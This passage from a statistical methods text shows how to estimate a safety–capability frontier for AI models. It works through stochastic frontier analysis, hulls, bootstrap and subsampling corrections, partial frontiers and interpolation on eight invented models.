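- Simar and Wilson use a bootstrap, which simulates new samples from the fitted model and re-estimates everything each time. It gives intervals for the shortfall even when the estimate is zero. In samples of 100 with equal variances, their 95% intervals for mean efficiency contained the true value 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the conventional intervals.
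- Cai and colleagues force the skewness to have the expected sign by setting a minimum share of the variance that must come from shortfall.
- Hafner, Manner and Simar (2018), in *The “wrong skewness” problem in stochastic frontier models*, replace the half-normal distribution with a more general one that can lean either way.
- Other models allow the noise itself to be skewed, so that a chance lean in the noise does not cancel out the shortfall.

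None of these remedies adds much information to a small sample. If the regression line stays the same, the frontier for the eight models would be about 2.1 points above it with a minimum share of 10%, and about 3.6 points above it with 30%. The choice of minimum would therefore largely determine the estimate, although Cai and colleagues offer a statistical criterion for setting it.

The choice of distribution can greatly change efficiency estimates. *Skewness Issues in Quantifying Efficiency* (Haschka and Wied, 2025) extended the approach of Hafner and colleagues to data that follow the same units over time. Haschka and Wied applied it to health care in German districts and found wrong skewness in ten of the 16 federal states. Their model put average efficiency in eastern Germany at around 0.71, while an earlier study that used the standard assumption had put it above 0.99.

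Changing the shortfall distribution may not help if the shortfalls hardly vary. Horrace and Wright (2016), in *Stationary Points for Parametric Stochastic Frontier Models*, show that many shortfall distributions lead to the same likelihood as their variance approaches zero. With normal noise, all of them reduce to least squares. The data then contain too little information to choose between them, and Horrace and Wright warn that this can happen even in fairly large samples.

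### Why noise hides the frontier

Without noise, no model can score above the frontier, and the highest-scoring models show roughly where it is. Normal noise has no upper limit, so scores thin out gradually above the frontier, and the plot has no visible edge where attainable safety ends. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) point out in *Assignment at the Frontier* that the highest observed result may reflect a large positive error instead of a unit close to the frontier.

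An analyst who doesn't want to assume a distribution for the shortfalls has to undo the blurring, which statisticians call deconvolution. A rough calculation shows why this is so difficult. To locate an edge to within δ points, the analyst needs to detect features of the distribution about δ points wide. Normal noise shrinks features of that width by a factor of about exp(−σᵥ²/2δ²), while the random error from having only n models is about 1/√n. The features are detectable only if the first quantity is larger than the second, which requires

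δ > σᵥ/√(ln n)

The best possible accuracy therefore improves only with the logarithm of the number of models. To halve δ, ln n must be four times as large, which means raising n to the fourth power. An analyst with eight models would need 4,096, and one with 100 would need 100 million. Without noise, the free disposal hull needs only four times as many models to halve its error. Knowing σᵥ exactly doesn't change the logarithmic rate.

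SFA avoids this rate by assuming the shape of the shortfall distribution. If the half-normal assumption is right and there is plenty of shortfall, the error shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). If there is no shortfall, Papadopoulos and Parmeter give a rate of n^(−1/6) for the estimate of λ, so halving its error takes 64 times as many observations. Much of SFA's apparent precision thus comes from the assumed shape, which can't be tested with a small set of models.

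### Using the known noise

Economists have to estimate the noise because they rarely know how much luck affected a farm or a factory, but the standard error of a benchmark score can be calculated when the number of test items is known. For the eight models, the squared standard errors range from 2.8 for A to 12.0 for G and average 7.6. Using this average as the noise variance supplies the second equation, so the skewness is no longer needed.

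The residual variance is 24.9, so

0.363σᵤ² = 24.9 − 7.6 = 17.3

This gives σᵤ ≈ 6.9 and a mean shortfall of 0.80 × 6.9 ≈ 5.5 points. Raising the regression line by this amount gives s = 116.5 − 0.519c.

| Method | Points above regression line | Frontier at 62 | Frontier at 72 | Frontier at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFA | 0 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 |
| SFA with known noise | 5.5 | 84.3 | 79.1 | 67.2 |
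| Corrected least squares | 9.2 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 70.9 |

Standard SFA can be ruled out if the assumptions about the noise are right. It attributes all the scatter to noise with a standard deviation of 5.0 points, but the choice of items produces noise of only about 2.8 points. With noise that small, fewer than one set of scores in a thousand would scatter this much around a straight line. Something other than noise must also contribute to the scatter, and shortfall from the frontier is the obvious candidate.

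Only model E lies above the known-noise frontier, by 3.7 points, or 1.6 of its standard errors. This is unremarkable for the largest upward error among eight models.

The estimate of 5.5 points still depends on several assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change | Points above regression line |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| Divide the squared residuals by 6 instead of 8 | 6.7 |
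| Double the noise variance | 4.1 |
| Halve the noise variance | 6.1 |
| Exponential shortfall | 4.2 |
| Uniform shortfall, from zero to a maximum | 7.2 |

The first change is a standard correction. Fitting a line uses two degrees of freedom, so dividing by the number of models underestimates the residual variance. With eight models the correction matters, and 6.7 is arguably the better estimate.

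The noise variance could be too low because the simple formula leaves out the noise added by groups of related items and by errors from an automated judge. It could also be too high because developers and evaluators usually give every model the same items. An easy set then raises all the scores together, which moves the whole line without adding to the scatter around it. If half of each model's noise variance is shared in this way, the scatter contains only 3.8 of the 7.6, and the frontier is 6.1 points above the line. The shared noise then becomes an error in the height of the whole frontier.

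The last two rows replace the half-normal distribution with an exponential and a uniform distribution of the same variance. The exponential, which Aigner and colleagues also considered, has a longer tail, so a smaller mean shortfall is enough to explain the scatter. The uniform has no tail, so the mean shortfall must be larger. Eight models are too few for any plausible test to distinguish the three distributions.

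There is also a limit that doesn't depend on a particular distribution. Ben-Moshe and Genesove derive a lower bound on the mean shortfall from its variance and skewness alone. A quantity that is never negative, with standard deviation τ and skewness g, must have a mean of at least

τ(√(g² + 4) − g)/2

This follows from the inequality (E[u²])² ≤ E[u]·E[u³]. In the example, τ is √17.3 = 4.16. If the noise is symmetric and the observed third moment is accurate, the shortfalls have a skewness of −51.9/4.16³ = −0.72 and a mean of at least 5.9 points. So if the wrong skewness is a real property of the shortfalls, their mean is larger than the half-normal model estimates. Standard SFA, by contrast, estimates no shortfall. The bound is unreliable here because the third moment is unreliable. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found in simulations that the estimated bound sometimes exceeds the estimated mean in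 small samples, as it does here.

The calculation also requires the frontier to be a straight line parallel to the regression line. If attainable safety is curved, the analyst will mistake some of the curvature for shortfall. The known-noise frontier reaches 100.9 at A's capability, which suggests that the line is too steep or too high there. And if shortfalls vary with capability, the frontier and the average have different slopes. Suppose the mean shortfall is 8 points at capability 30 and 3 at capability 90, perhaps because the developers of the most capable models have larger safety teams. The frontier would then fall 5 points more than the regression line over that range. Ben-Moshe and Genesove allow for this dependence, but their method needs repeated observations of each unit.

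Even if every assumption holds, eight models give only a rough estimate of the residual variance. If the residuals are approximately normal, a 95% interval for the variance runs from about 14 to 161, which puts the frontier anywhere from 3 to 16 points above the regression line.

### The shortfall of each model

The distance from a model to the estimated frontier still mixes its shortfall with its noise. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, separate the two by asking what shortfall to expect given that distance. If ε is the model's measured distance above the frontier (negative if it is below), the possible shortfalls follow a normal distribution cut off at zero. Before the cut, its centre and standard deviation are

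μ* = −εσᵤ²/σ² and σ* = σᵤσᵥ/σ

and the mean after the cut is

μ* + σ* φ(μ*/σ*)/Φ(μ*/σ*)

For the eight models, σᵤ² = 47.6 and σᵥ² = 7.6, so μ* is 86% of a model's distance below the frontier and σ* is 2.6 points.

| Model | Measured distance from frontier | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 below | 6.0 |
| B | 9.7 below | 8.4 |
| C | 0.6 below | 2.2 |
| D | 9.9 below | 8.6 |
| E | 3.7 above | 1.2 |
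| F | 4.5 below | 4.2 |
| G | 12.4 below | 10.7 |
| H | 3.8 below | 3.8 |

E has a positive expected shortfall even though it scored above the frontier. Its high score is probably partly luck, and its true safety could be a little below what was attainable. A's estimated shortfall of 6.0 is harder to believe, because the frontier at A's capability is above the maximum possible score. The ranking of B and D is also uncertain, since their estimates differ by only 0.2 points.

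Jondrow and colleagues used the method on 111 American power plants, whose inefficiency averaged about 10%. They estimated 37% inefficiency for the least efficient plant, with a 95% interval from 27% to 47%. The 95% interval for G's shortfall is about 5.7 to 15.7 points, so G almost certainly falls well short of the frontier if the fitted frontier is correct. The interval for E is 0 to 4 points.

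These intervals are too narrow in small samples because they treat σᵤ, σᵥ and the frontier as known. In Simar and Wilson's simulations with 100 units and equal variances, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true efficiency only 55% to 66% of the time, depending on where the unit lay. Their bootstrap intervals contained it 89% to 98% of the time.

Adding more units makes the frontier estimate more accurate, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about a single unit's shortfall. Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, give this as a reason for observing the same firms repeatedly. Benchmarkers can get a similar benefit by giving each model more items. With 800 items instead of 200, the noise variance would fall from 7.6 to 1.9, and the interval for G would narrow from ±5.0 points to ±2.7, if σᵤ and the frontier stayed the same.

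## Correcting for noise and for the small number of models

Eight models are too few to check the assumptions of stochastic frontier analysis, so an analyst may prefer to keep a hull and work out how far off it could be. Noise biases any hull upward, while a shortage of models biases it downward.

### Two biases in opposite directions

Suppose several models are equally safe and the analyst takes the highest measured score as the estimate. Noise probably raised that score, so the estimate is too high on average. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. If the noise is normal, the highest score exceeds the truth by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two models, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.42 with eight. With eight models and a standard error of 3 points, the excess averages 4.3 points.

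The curse is weaker when the models really differ, because noise is then less likely to determine which one ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) simulated a choice between three options. In the figures as corrected in 2007, the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when the options are equal, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. A hull's error is smaller, because the hull should be compared with the safest model's true score, and the winner is sometimes a less safe model. With gaps of one standard deviation, the hull's error is about 0.2.

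At capability 81, the free disposal hull is the highest score among F, G and H. On average, the hull would be about 2.9 points too high if these models were equally safe, but only about half a point too high if their true scores were exactly the measured 70, 60 and 66.

The other bias comes from the shortfalls. Suppose they are exponential with mean m and every score is exact. The chance that all k models fall short by more than x is (e^(−x/m))^k = e^(−kx/m). This is the tail probability of an exponential with mean m/k, so the best of the k models falls short by m/k on average.

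The next table assumes a standard error of 3 points, a mean shortfall of 6 points and a frontier that is level across the models compared. A plus sign means the highest score is above the frontier on average.

| Number of models | Noise alone | Shortfall alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | +1.7 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| 3 | +2.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | +3.5 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
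| 8 | +4.3 | −0.8 | +1.4 |

The biases don't simply add up. For three models, the separate figures sum to +0.5, but the actual bias is −1.0. The noise column assumes that all the models are equally safe, but their shortfalls differ, so fewer of them are close enough for noise to change their order.

In this example the biases cancel at between three and five models, but an analyst can't rely on that because the number of models that could set the hull changes along the curve. Only H is available at capability 90, while three models are available at 81 and eight at 30, although the less safe ones are unlikely to set it. The hull could easily be too low at the capable end and too high elsewhere. Whether the biases cancel also depends on the mean shortfall, which was estimated in the previous section only as somewhere between about 3 and 16 points. Even if they cancel on average, the error for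 a particular set of models can be large.

More models would not solve the problem, because the shortfall bias shrinks while the noise bias keeps growing. Simar (2003), in *How to Improve the Performances of DEA/FDH Estimators*, puts the error that noise causes in an envelope at roughly one standard deviation of the noise. His remedy places the edge where the density of scores falls most steeply, instead of at the highest score. If the noise is small, this reduces the error to the order of the noise variance. However, the simulations he cites for the basic method used 20 to 1,000 observations and noise 10% to 20% as large as the spread of the true values. The invented set has only eight points, too few to estimate a density, and its noise is about two-thirds as large as the estimated spread of the shortfalls.

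### Corrections in *The Capability Frontier*

The winner's curse is much stronger when an analyst picks a winner thousands of times from little data. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 language models ten times on every prompt in 16 benchmarks. Their frontier shows the best accuracy available at each cost if a perfectly informed router sends each prompt to the most suitable model, whereas a safety–capability frontier compares models on their overall scores.

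The simple way to estimate such a frontier is to take the highest average any model achieves over its ten runs of each prompt. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a prompt correctly, independently of one another. The highest-scoring model will get about 7.9 of its ten runs right on average, so the estimate will be about 79% for a prompt on which no router can exceed 50%. Most prompts are easier or harder than this, so luck inflates their estimates less. Across the benchmarks, Fowler and colleagues found that this method inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%, and by 1.2% on average. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, their correction lowered the estimate from 53.6 to 49.1.

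They propose two corrections. The first extrapolates to an unlimited number of runs. The analyst calculates the inflated accuracy using different numbers of runs, G, and fits the curve

accuracy(G) = α + βG^(−λ)

where α is the accuracy that would remain with unlimited runs. In their simulations, λ was between 0.25 and 0.75, but the curve fitted well only with about 50 runs or more. With ten runs, they used a more flexible curve with two extra parameters, and they acknowledge that the extrapolation is uncertain.

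The second correction is a statistical model of how the results arise. Each prompt has a difficulty and a topic, each language model has an aptitude for each topic, and a small neural network turns these into a probability of success. The router then chooses using the fitted probabilities instead of the raw averages, so a lucky run on one prompt counts for less. Fowler and colleagues describe some of the structure as ad hoc. The statistical model treats runs as independent once difficulty, topic and aptitude are known, which may be wrong for language models with similar training data.

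The paper says that the simple method overestimates cost, but in its own table the simple method's average costs are about a third lower than the corrected ones. One would expect an underestimate from choosing the runs that happened to have low costs.

Neither correction is easy to apply to eight overall scores. An analyst who has the item results could use fewer items and extrapolate, but this would only remove noise. The estimate would converge on the safety of the best existing model, which may be well below the attainable frontier.

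### More items per model

Testing each model on more items is the most dependable way to reduce noise. Using four times as many items halves the standard error, which also halves the winner's curse among equally safe models.

Adding test items doesn't reduce the shortfall bias, and it can make the hull's average error larger. For five models in the table above, quadrupling the items changes the average error from +0.4 to about −0.7, and with unlimited items it would be −1.2. The extra testing is still worthwhile because it makes the estimate less variable and the hull a more reliable lower bound.

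### How likely each model is to be undominated

An analyst who can't run more tests can at least report how certain the Pareto front is. F leads H by 4 points on safety, and the standard error of the difference is 4.7. If the errors are normal and independent, and nothing else is known about the two models, the probability that F is truly safer is Φ(4/4.7), or about 0.80. A model is truly undominated if it is safer than every more capable model. The following table treats the capability scores as exact.

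| Model | On the measured front | Probability of being truly undominated |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.86 |
| B | no | 0.02 |
| C | yes | 0.84 |
| D | no | below 0.01 |
| E | yes | above 0.99 |
| F | yes | 0.80 |
| G | no | 0.11 |
| H | yes | 1 |

H's probability of being on the true front is 1 only because no model is more capable. The probability that the front consists of exactly A, C, E, F and H is only about one half, even though each of the five is likely to be on it.

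If all the models took the same items and the correlation between their item results is 0.5, F's probability of beating H rises to 0.89. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (2019) multiplies an option's probabilities of winning on each score to get the probability that it dominates another, which lets us include noise in the capability scores too. With a standard error of 3 points on each capability score, H is truly more capable than F with probability 0.98, so it dominates F with probability 0.98 × 0.20, or about 0.19. This multiplication requires the errors in the two scores to be independent, which they may not be on a test like AgentHarm, where failing a task counts as safe.

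The probabilities also show where extra testing would help most. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) distinguishes between wrongly including a dominated option and wrongly leaving out an undominated one, and describes a procedure that gives the next test to whichever option is most likely to change the observed set. In the example, F and H would be good candidates for more testing, as would C and E. More items for D would almost certainly be wasted.

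### Resampling the items

Resampling gives similar probabilities without assuming normally distributed errors. The analyst draws 200 items with replacement from the original 200, rescores every model on that draw, and recalculates the frontier. This is repeated thousands of times. Using the same draw for every model preserves the errors they share because they were tested on the same items.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) used 10,000 resamples to check frontiers between trustworthiness and length of reasoning. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the original model appeared on the frontier in 91.2% of resamples and a compression method called TokenSkip in 99.8%, but the exact set of methods on the original frontier recurred in only 30.8%. A claim that a particular method is on the frontier can therefore be fairly reliable even when the full list of members is uncertain.

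Resampling the test items accounts for uncertainty from the choice of items, but not from the choice of models. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) recalculates its frontiers on 10,000 resamples of questions and answers from six models, and warns that the resulting intervals do not cover a wider population of model families. In the example of eight invented models, resampling items cannot show what a careful developer might have achieved at capability 72.

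The bootstrap also repeats the winner's curse, because each resample adds noise to scores that already contain it. At capability 81, where the hull is 70, the resampled hulls average about 70.5. Subtracting the extra half point corrects too little if the leading models are nearly tied. The bootstrap treats a chance gap between their original scores as a real difference, so close scores are rarer in the resamples than they would be if the models were tested again.

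Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, deal with this by drawing fewer items than the test contains. Smaller draws are noisier, so chance gaps between the models matter less. For each draw, the analyst finds the top model and records how far its score on the draw exceeds its score on the full test. The correction is the average excess multiplied by √(m/N), where m is the number of items in the draw and N is the number in the full test. This factor scales the excess down to the noise level of the full test.

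Across 14 benchmarks, the correction lowered the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. The airline section of Tau2-Bench, a customer service test, is about the size considered here, with seven models and 50 tasks. Its top score fell from 69.0 to 65.9, and the method could not clearly separate the top five models. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing a winner on half the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average discrepancy for the winner from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

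Xu and colleagues draw 117 items by default for a 200-item test. If the errors for F, G and H are independent, their method lowers the top score from 70 to about 68. This figure estimates the true safety of whichever model scored highest. That model can't be safer than the safest model in the set, so the correction is cautious for a hull. Xu and colleagues warn that the method may overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise, as they could well be for F and H. The method also assumes a fixed set of models, so lowering the hull by 2 points could move it further from the attainable frontier if all three developers fell well short of that frontier.

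### Leaving out one model

An analyst can remove each model in turn and redraw the curve to see how much it depends on the choice of models. The table gives the results for capability 72.

| Model removed | Free disposal hull | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80.1 |
| E | 70 | 76.7 |
| F | 66 | 80.1 |
| H | 70 | 78.5 |
| A, B, C, D or G | 70 | 80.1 |

Each estimate depends on only one or two models. Removing F lowers the free disposal hull by 4 points. The convex hull depends on E and H, which are 10 and 18 points of capability away, so their scores must be accurate even if the analyst only cares about models near 72.

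Removing a model can only lower a hull or leave it unchanged, but the next model released could raise it a great deal, so the changes in the table do not give a margin of error. The 10-point difference between the two hulls is larger than any of these changes, so the assumption about mixtures matters more here than any one model.

Leaving out the top model can also roughly correct the shortfall bias. If shortfalls are exponential and scores are exact, the best of k models leads the second-best by m/(k − 1) on average and falls short of the frontier by m/k on average. The analyst can therefore correct the top score by adding (k − 1)/k of its lead. At capability 72, three models are capable enough to count toward the free disposal hull, and F scores 70, 4 points ahead of H, so the corrected estimate is 70 + 2/3 × 4 = 72.7.

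This correction is fragile because the 4-point lead has a standard error of 4.7 and the argument assumes that the frontier is level from F to H. Noise also increases the lead on average, so a lucky score for F would raise the estimate both directly and through the correction. Applying the noise and shortfall corrections together would not be much better, because both rely on the same uncertain gap.

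### Why resampling the models fails

The ordinary bootstrap would resample eight models with replacement from the original eight and recompute the hull each time. This works for an average, but Simar and Wilson (2026) note in *Nonparametric Models of Production* that it is inconsistent for frontiers, meaning it gives wrong answers even with unlimited data.

At capability 72, the resampled free disposal hull is 70 whenever the draw includes F, which happens with probability 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66%. The hull is 66 in another 24% of draws and 60 in 8%, and the remaining 2% contain no model capable enough. A standard 95% interval would therefore run from 60 to 70. But if the scores are exact and free disposal holds, the attainable frontier is at least 70, so every value in the interval except its upper endpoint is too low.

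Adding more models doesn't fix this. The chance that a resample includes the model that sets the hull approaches 63% as the sample grows, so most resamples still reproduce the original estimate exactly. The estimate's real error is almost never zero, because a sample almost never includes a model exactly on the frontier.

Subsampling solves the problem in theory by drawing fewer models than the original sample contains. In a large sample, a small draw rarely includes the best model. The gap between the small draw's hull and the full sample's hull then resembles the gap between the full sample's hull and the frontier, after an adjustment for sample size. Simar and Wilson caution that reliable results in finite samples depend critically on the size of the draw.

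*Partial frontier efficiency analysis for Stata* (Tauchmann, 2011) describes software that by default draws N^(2/3) of N units, or four of the eight models. Drawing without replacement gives 70 possible sets. At capability 72, the hull is 70 in 35 of these sets, 66 in 20 and 60 in ten, and the other five contain no model that capable. The distances to the full hull can therefore only be 0, 4 or 10 points. For the free disposal hull, the adjustment multiplies these distances by √(4/8), so the interval for the frontier runs from 70 to 77. Drawing two models instead gives an interval from 70 to 75, and the data cannot show which interval is better. Over a third of the pairs give no estimate.

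The results are worst at the high-capability end. H is the only model at capability 90, so every draw that gives an estimate there gives 66, and the calculated standard error is zero. Tauchmann warns of this problem for units with few or no peers. Noise also undermines these methods because subsampling treats every observed score as attainable. Simar concludes that any bootstrap built on an ordinary envelope is flawed when the scores contain noise.

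### Partial frontiers

Partial frontiers, which let some models lie above the curve, come in two common kinds. Both start from the models at or above a given capability level.

The order-m frontier is the safety an analyst could expect from the best of m models drawn at random from this group, with replacement. Tauchmann's software repeats the draw 200 times by default and averages the results, but Daouia and Gijbels give an exact formula. If the N scores in the group are y₁ to y_N from lowest to highest, the order-m frontier is

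Σᵢ yᵢ[(i/N)^m − ((i − 1)/N)^m]

where the bracket is the probability that the i-th score is the highest of the m draws. At capability 72, the scores are 60, 66 and 70. With m = 2, their probabilities are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the frontier is 67.6.

The order-α frontier is a quantile, the lowest score such that at least a share α of the group scores at or below it. It is closely related to the order-m frontier, which is the mean of the best score in m draws from the group. Daouia and Gijbels show that the order-α frontier is the median of that best score when α = (1/2)^(1/m).

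| Capability | Models in the group | Free disposal hull | Order-m, m = 4 | Order-m, m = 25 | Order-α, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 94 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 91 |
| 62 | 4 | 88 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 88 |
| 72 | 3 | 70 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 90 | 1 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

With so few models, the usual settings produce frontiers that barely differ from the hull. Simar and Wilson mention 25, 50 and 100 as typical values of m, and the frontier at m = 25 is within about a tenth of a point of the hull everywhere. The order-α frontier equals the hull whenever α exceeds (N − 1)/N, so α = 0.95 has no effect unless the group contains at least 20 models. Simar and Wilson also suggest choosing m so that a fixed share of units, such as 5%, lies outside the frontier, but with eight models, even one outside the frontier is 12.5%.

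Smaller values of m or α lower the frontier, but often in the wrong place. With m = 4, Tauchmann's default for eight units, the frontier at capability 62 falls 6 points below E, even though E's 18-point lead over F is very unlikely to be luck. The method lowers the frontier because E is the only safe model in its group, regardless of how reliable E's score is. At capability 90, H is the only model in its group, so no value of m or α changes the frontier, although H has one of the largest standard errors in the set.

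Partial frontiers also offer only limited protection against a bad score. Daouia and Gijbels prove that a single outlier can ruin the order-m frontier, just as it can the hull, whatever the value of m, because the frontier is an average. With the earlier typo in H's safety score (96 instead of 66), the order-4 frontier at capability 72 jumps from 69.1 to 90.7, while the order-α frontier with α = 0.6 moves only from 66 to 70. The order-α frontier can resist outliers while α is low enough to exclude them, but once it fails, it is more sensitive to them than the order-m frontier. Daouia and Gijbels recommend calculating both and checking whether they lead to similar conclusions.

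For a fixed m or α, the estimation error of a partial frontier shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, and the ordinary bootstrap works. But a partial frontier differs from attainable safety. Adding the three careless developers' models from earlier lowers the order-4 frontier at capability 30 from 90.2 to 87.7, even though the safest model in the set still scores 94. With a small m, the frontier measures how well the best of a few typical developers does, which depends on who else is releasing models.

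## Gaps between model sizes and extrapolation

At capability levels where nobody has tested a model, any estimate depends on the assumed shape of the frontier. Correcting for noise or sample size cannot supply the missing data. The two test questions, about capability 72 and capability 95, show how much the assumed shape matters.

### Answers to the two test questions

| Method | At 72 | At 95 | Main assumption where there are no models |
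|---|---|---|---|
| Order-m frontier, m = 4 | 69.1 | none | The average best of four draws from F, G and H is the benchmark |
| Free disposal hull | 70 | none | A less capable model can be as safe as F |
| Standard SFA | 73.6 | 61.7 | The frontier is a straight line and all the scatter is noise |
| Isotonic fit, shifted up | 75 | none | The frontier is the same distance above the average everywhere |
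| Line between neighbouring undominated models | 78.5 | 63.8 | Safety falls steadily from E to F, and from F through H |
| SFA with known noise | 79.1 | 67.2 | The frontier is a straight line and the scatter beyond item noise is shortfall |
| Convex hull | 80.1 | 62.1 | Safety falls steadily from E through H |
| Corrected least squares | 82.8 | 70.9 | The frontier is a straight line and E is exactly on it |

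The convex hull and the line between neighbours both stop at H. Their figures for 95 come from the analyst's decision to extend the last segment, which is not part of either method.

At capability 72, the estimates range from 69.1 to 82.8. Three of them fall between 78.5 and 80.1, but they use different evidence, so a change in one model's score can separate them. The line between neighbours depends on E and F, the convex hull on E and H, and SFA with known noise on all eight models. If F had scored 67 instead of 70, the line between neighbours would have dropped to 76.9 and the convex hull would not have changed.

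The estimates at capability 95 differ mostly because the methods place the frontier at different heights at H's capability. H scored 66, but corrected least squares puts the frontier there at 73.5 and SFA with known noise puts it at 69.8, so both extrapolate from a higher point. The slopes matter less because the extrapolation covers only five points of capability.

### Why a smooth curve hides the gap

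A staircase that drops 18 points just after capability 62 makes the gap obvious. A smooth curve through the same models shows no visible change across the gap, so readers see no reason to trust it less at 72 than at 48.

A frontier that drops sharply just after E fits the eight models as well as one that stays flat until just before F, yet the two differ by 18 points at capability 72. A smooth curve gives a value near the middle because of its formula.

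Error bands don't show the problem either. The usual 95% interval for the regression line is ±5.6 points at capability 72, but ±9.2 at capability 30, where A was measured. The interval widens with distance from the average capability, 61.6, regardless of how far away the nearest model is. The formula also assumes that the relationship is a straight line, which nobody can check inside the gap.

Adding a squared term for capability, which lets the fitted line bend, gives some idea of how much the formula matters. The term reduces the sum of squared residuals only from 199 to 178, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either the straight line or the curve. It raises the fitted average from 73.6 to 75.1 at capability 72 and lowers it from 61.7 to 58.3 at capability 95. At capability 110, the two fits are more than nine points apart.

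### Joining the steps with straight lines

Joining neighbouring undominated models with straight lines is a compromise between the staircase and the convex hull. Jeong and Simar (2004) developed this method for any number of inputs and outputs in *Linearly interpolated FDH efficiency score for nonconvex frontiers*. They argued that if the true frontier is continuous, smoothing an estimate that jumps can probably improve it.

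With two scores, the analyst finds the undominated models and joins each one to the next, here A to C, C to E, E to F and F to H. Unlike the convex hull, the curve can bend either way, so F stays on it. With more scores, it is no longer obvious which models are neighbours, so Jeong and Simar use a method from computational geometry to find them.

They compared this curve with the plain free disposal hull in 500 simulated samples for each setting. The table shows the average estimates of one producer's efficiency.

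| Setting | True value | Sample size | Free disposal hull | Interpolated hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, two outputs | 2.00 | 100 | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| Two inputs, two outputs | 2.00 | 400 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| Four inputs, one output | 1.42 | 100 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Four inputs, one output | 1.42 | 400 | 1.18 | 1.31 |

In simulations, interpolation removed about half the bias or slightly more and made the mean squared error roughly four times smaller. However, its error still shrinks at the same rate as the free disposal hull's as the sample grows. The simulations had no measurement noise, and their smallest samples had 100 units. They give good reason to interpolate when the frontier is continuous and the scores are accurate, but they don't show how well interpolation works with eight noisy scores.

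Daouia and Laurent (2026) note in *Robust Frontier and Efficiency Analysis with frontiles* that the free disposal hull, its interpolated version and DEA all tend to underestimate the true frontier. The interpolated version can still overestimate it, however. If attainable safety drops sharply just after capability 62, the line from E to F is too high across most of the gap, even when both scores are exact. Interpolating therefore gives up the lower bound that the staircase provides.

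Daouia and Laurent illustrate the choice between shapes by plotting the ranking points of leading male tennis players in 2017 against the number of matches each had won. Rafael Nadal and Roger Federer were far ahead of the others. A concave frontier that reaches up to them would class players with roughly 4,000 to 6,000 points as highly inefficient, which is implausible. A frontier that only has to rise fits those players much better, but it turns very steep after about 50 wins. The steep part, like the segment from E to F, depends on a few data points at its ends.

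The interpolated curve also behaves oddly when scores are noisy, because it can rise when a model's score falls. If F had passed 133 items instead of 140, the estimate at capability 72 would be 76.7. If F had passed 131, H would dominate it, the curve would run straight from E to H, and the estimate would be 80.1. Neither the free disposal hull nor the convex hull can rise in this way.

### Model families

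A straight line across the gap is more reasonable if the same developer made the models at both ends. Developers usually train the different sizes of a model with similar data and safety training, so if E and H are the medium and large versions of one model, a version between them would probably have a safety score between theirs. If E and H come from different companies, the line mixes the effect of size with the effect of different training. The differences between companies in Wang and colleagues' data suggest that the effect of training can be large.

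Economists compare groups like these using a metafrontier, which is the envelope of the groups' individual frontiers. *Metafrontier frameworks for the study of firm-level efficiencies and technology ratios* (O'Donnell, Rao and Battese, 2008) uses one to compare the efficiency of firms in different groups, and applies the method to agriculture in different countries. A producer's distance from the metafrontier combines its distance from its own group's frontier with the distance between that frontier and the metafrontier.

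For AI models, the groups can be families. The next table shows the highest result at capability 72 when we interpolate only within families, under different assumptions about which of the eight models belong to the same family. We treat models outside the listed families as single models, which contribute only through free disposal.

| Families | Best estimate at 72 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
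| E and H; D and F | 80.1 | the line from E to H |
| C and E; D and F | 72.8 | the line from D to F |
| C and E; F and H | 70 | F, by free disposal |

The estimate changes by ten points even though the scores are the same in every row. Labelling the families on the plot is therefore worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and may matter more than choosing between two sophisticated estimators.

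Some analysts make the metafrontier convex by running DEA on all the groups together, but pooling the groups doesn't make mixtures of them possible. In the last row of the table, a convex metafrontier would give 80.1 instead of 70 at capability 72. The whole difference comes from mixing E and H, which have different recipes in that case. A company could route queries between the two, but it couldn't train a model with 64% of one recipe and 36% of the other. For questions about a single new model, the metafrontier should stay nonconvex even if each family's own frontier is convex.

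Families are a weaker guide when they have only two or three members. In a family of two where the larger model is less safe, neither model dominates the other, so both have a shortfall of zero within the family. In such a family, the calculation would attribute D's whole ten-point distance from the free disposal hull to its developer's recipe. A developer may also do more safety work on its largest model than on the smaller ones, or train the small ones to imitate the large one. The developer's documentation is worth checking for such differences before drawing the line.

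### Quantile curves from thousands of models

With thousands of models, an analyst can test a curve's shape instead of assuming it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well models can score on six benchmarks given the computing power used to train them. They used existing results for about 5,000 models and tested about 2,400 more. Their frontier relates capability to training compute, not safety to capability, but the statistical problem is the same.

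Most of the models are versions of a base model, such as Llama-3-8B, that somebody has trained further. At each level of compute, Zhang and colleagues estimate the 0.98 quantile, which is the score that 98% of models do not exceed. As a function of log compute z, their preferred curve is a sigmoid:

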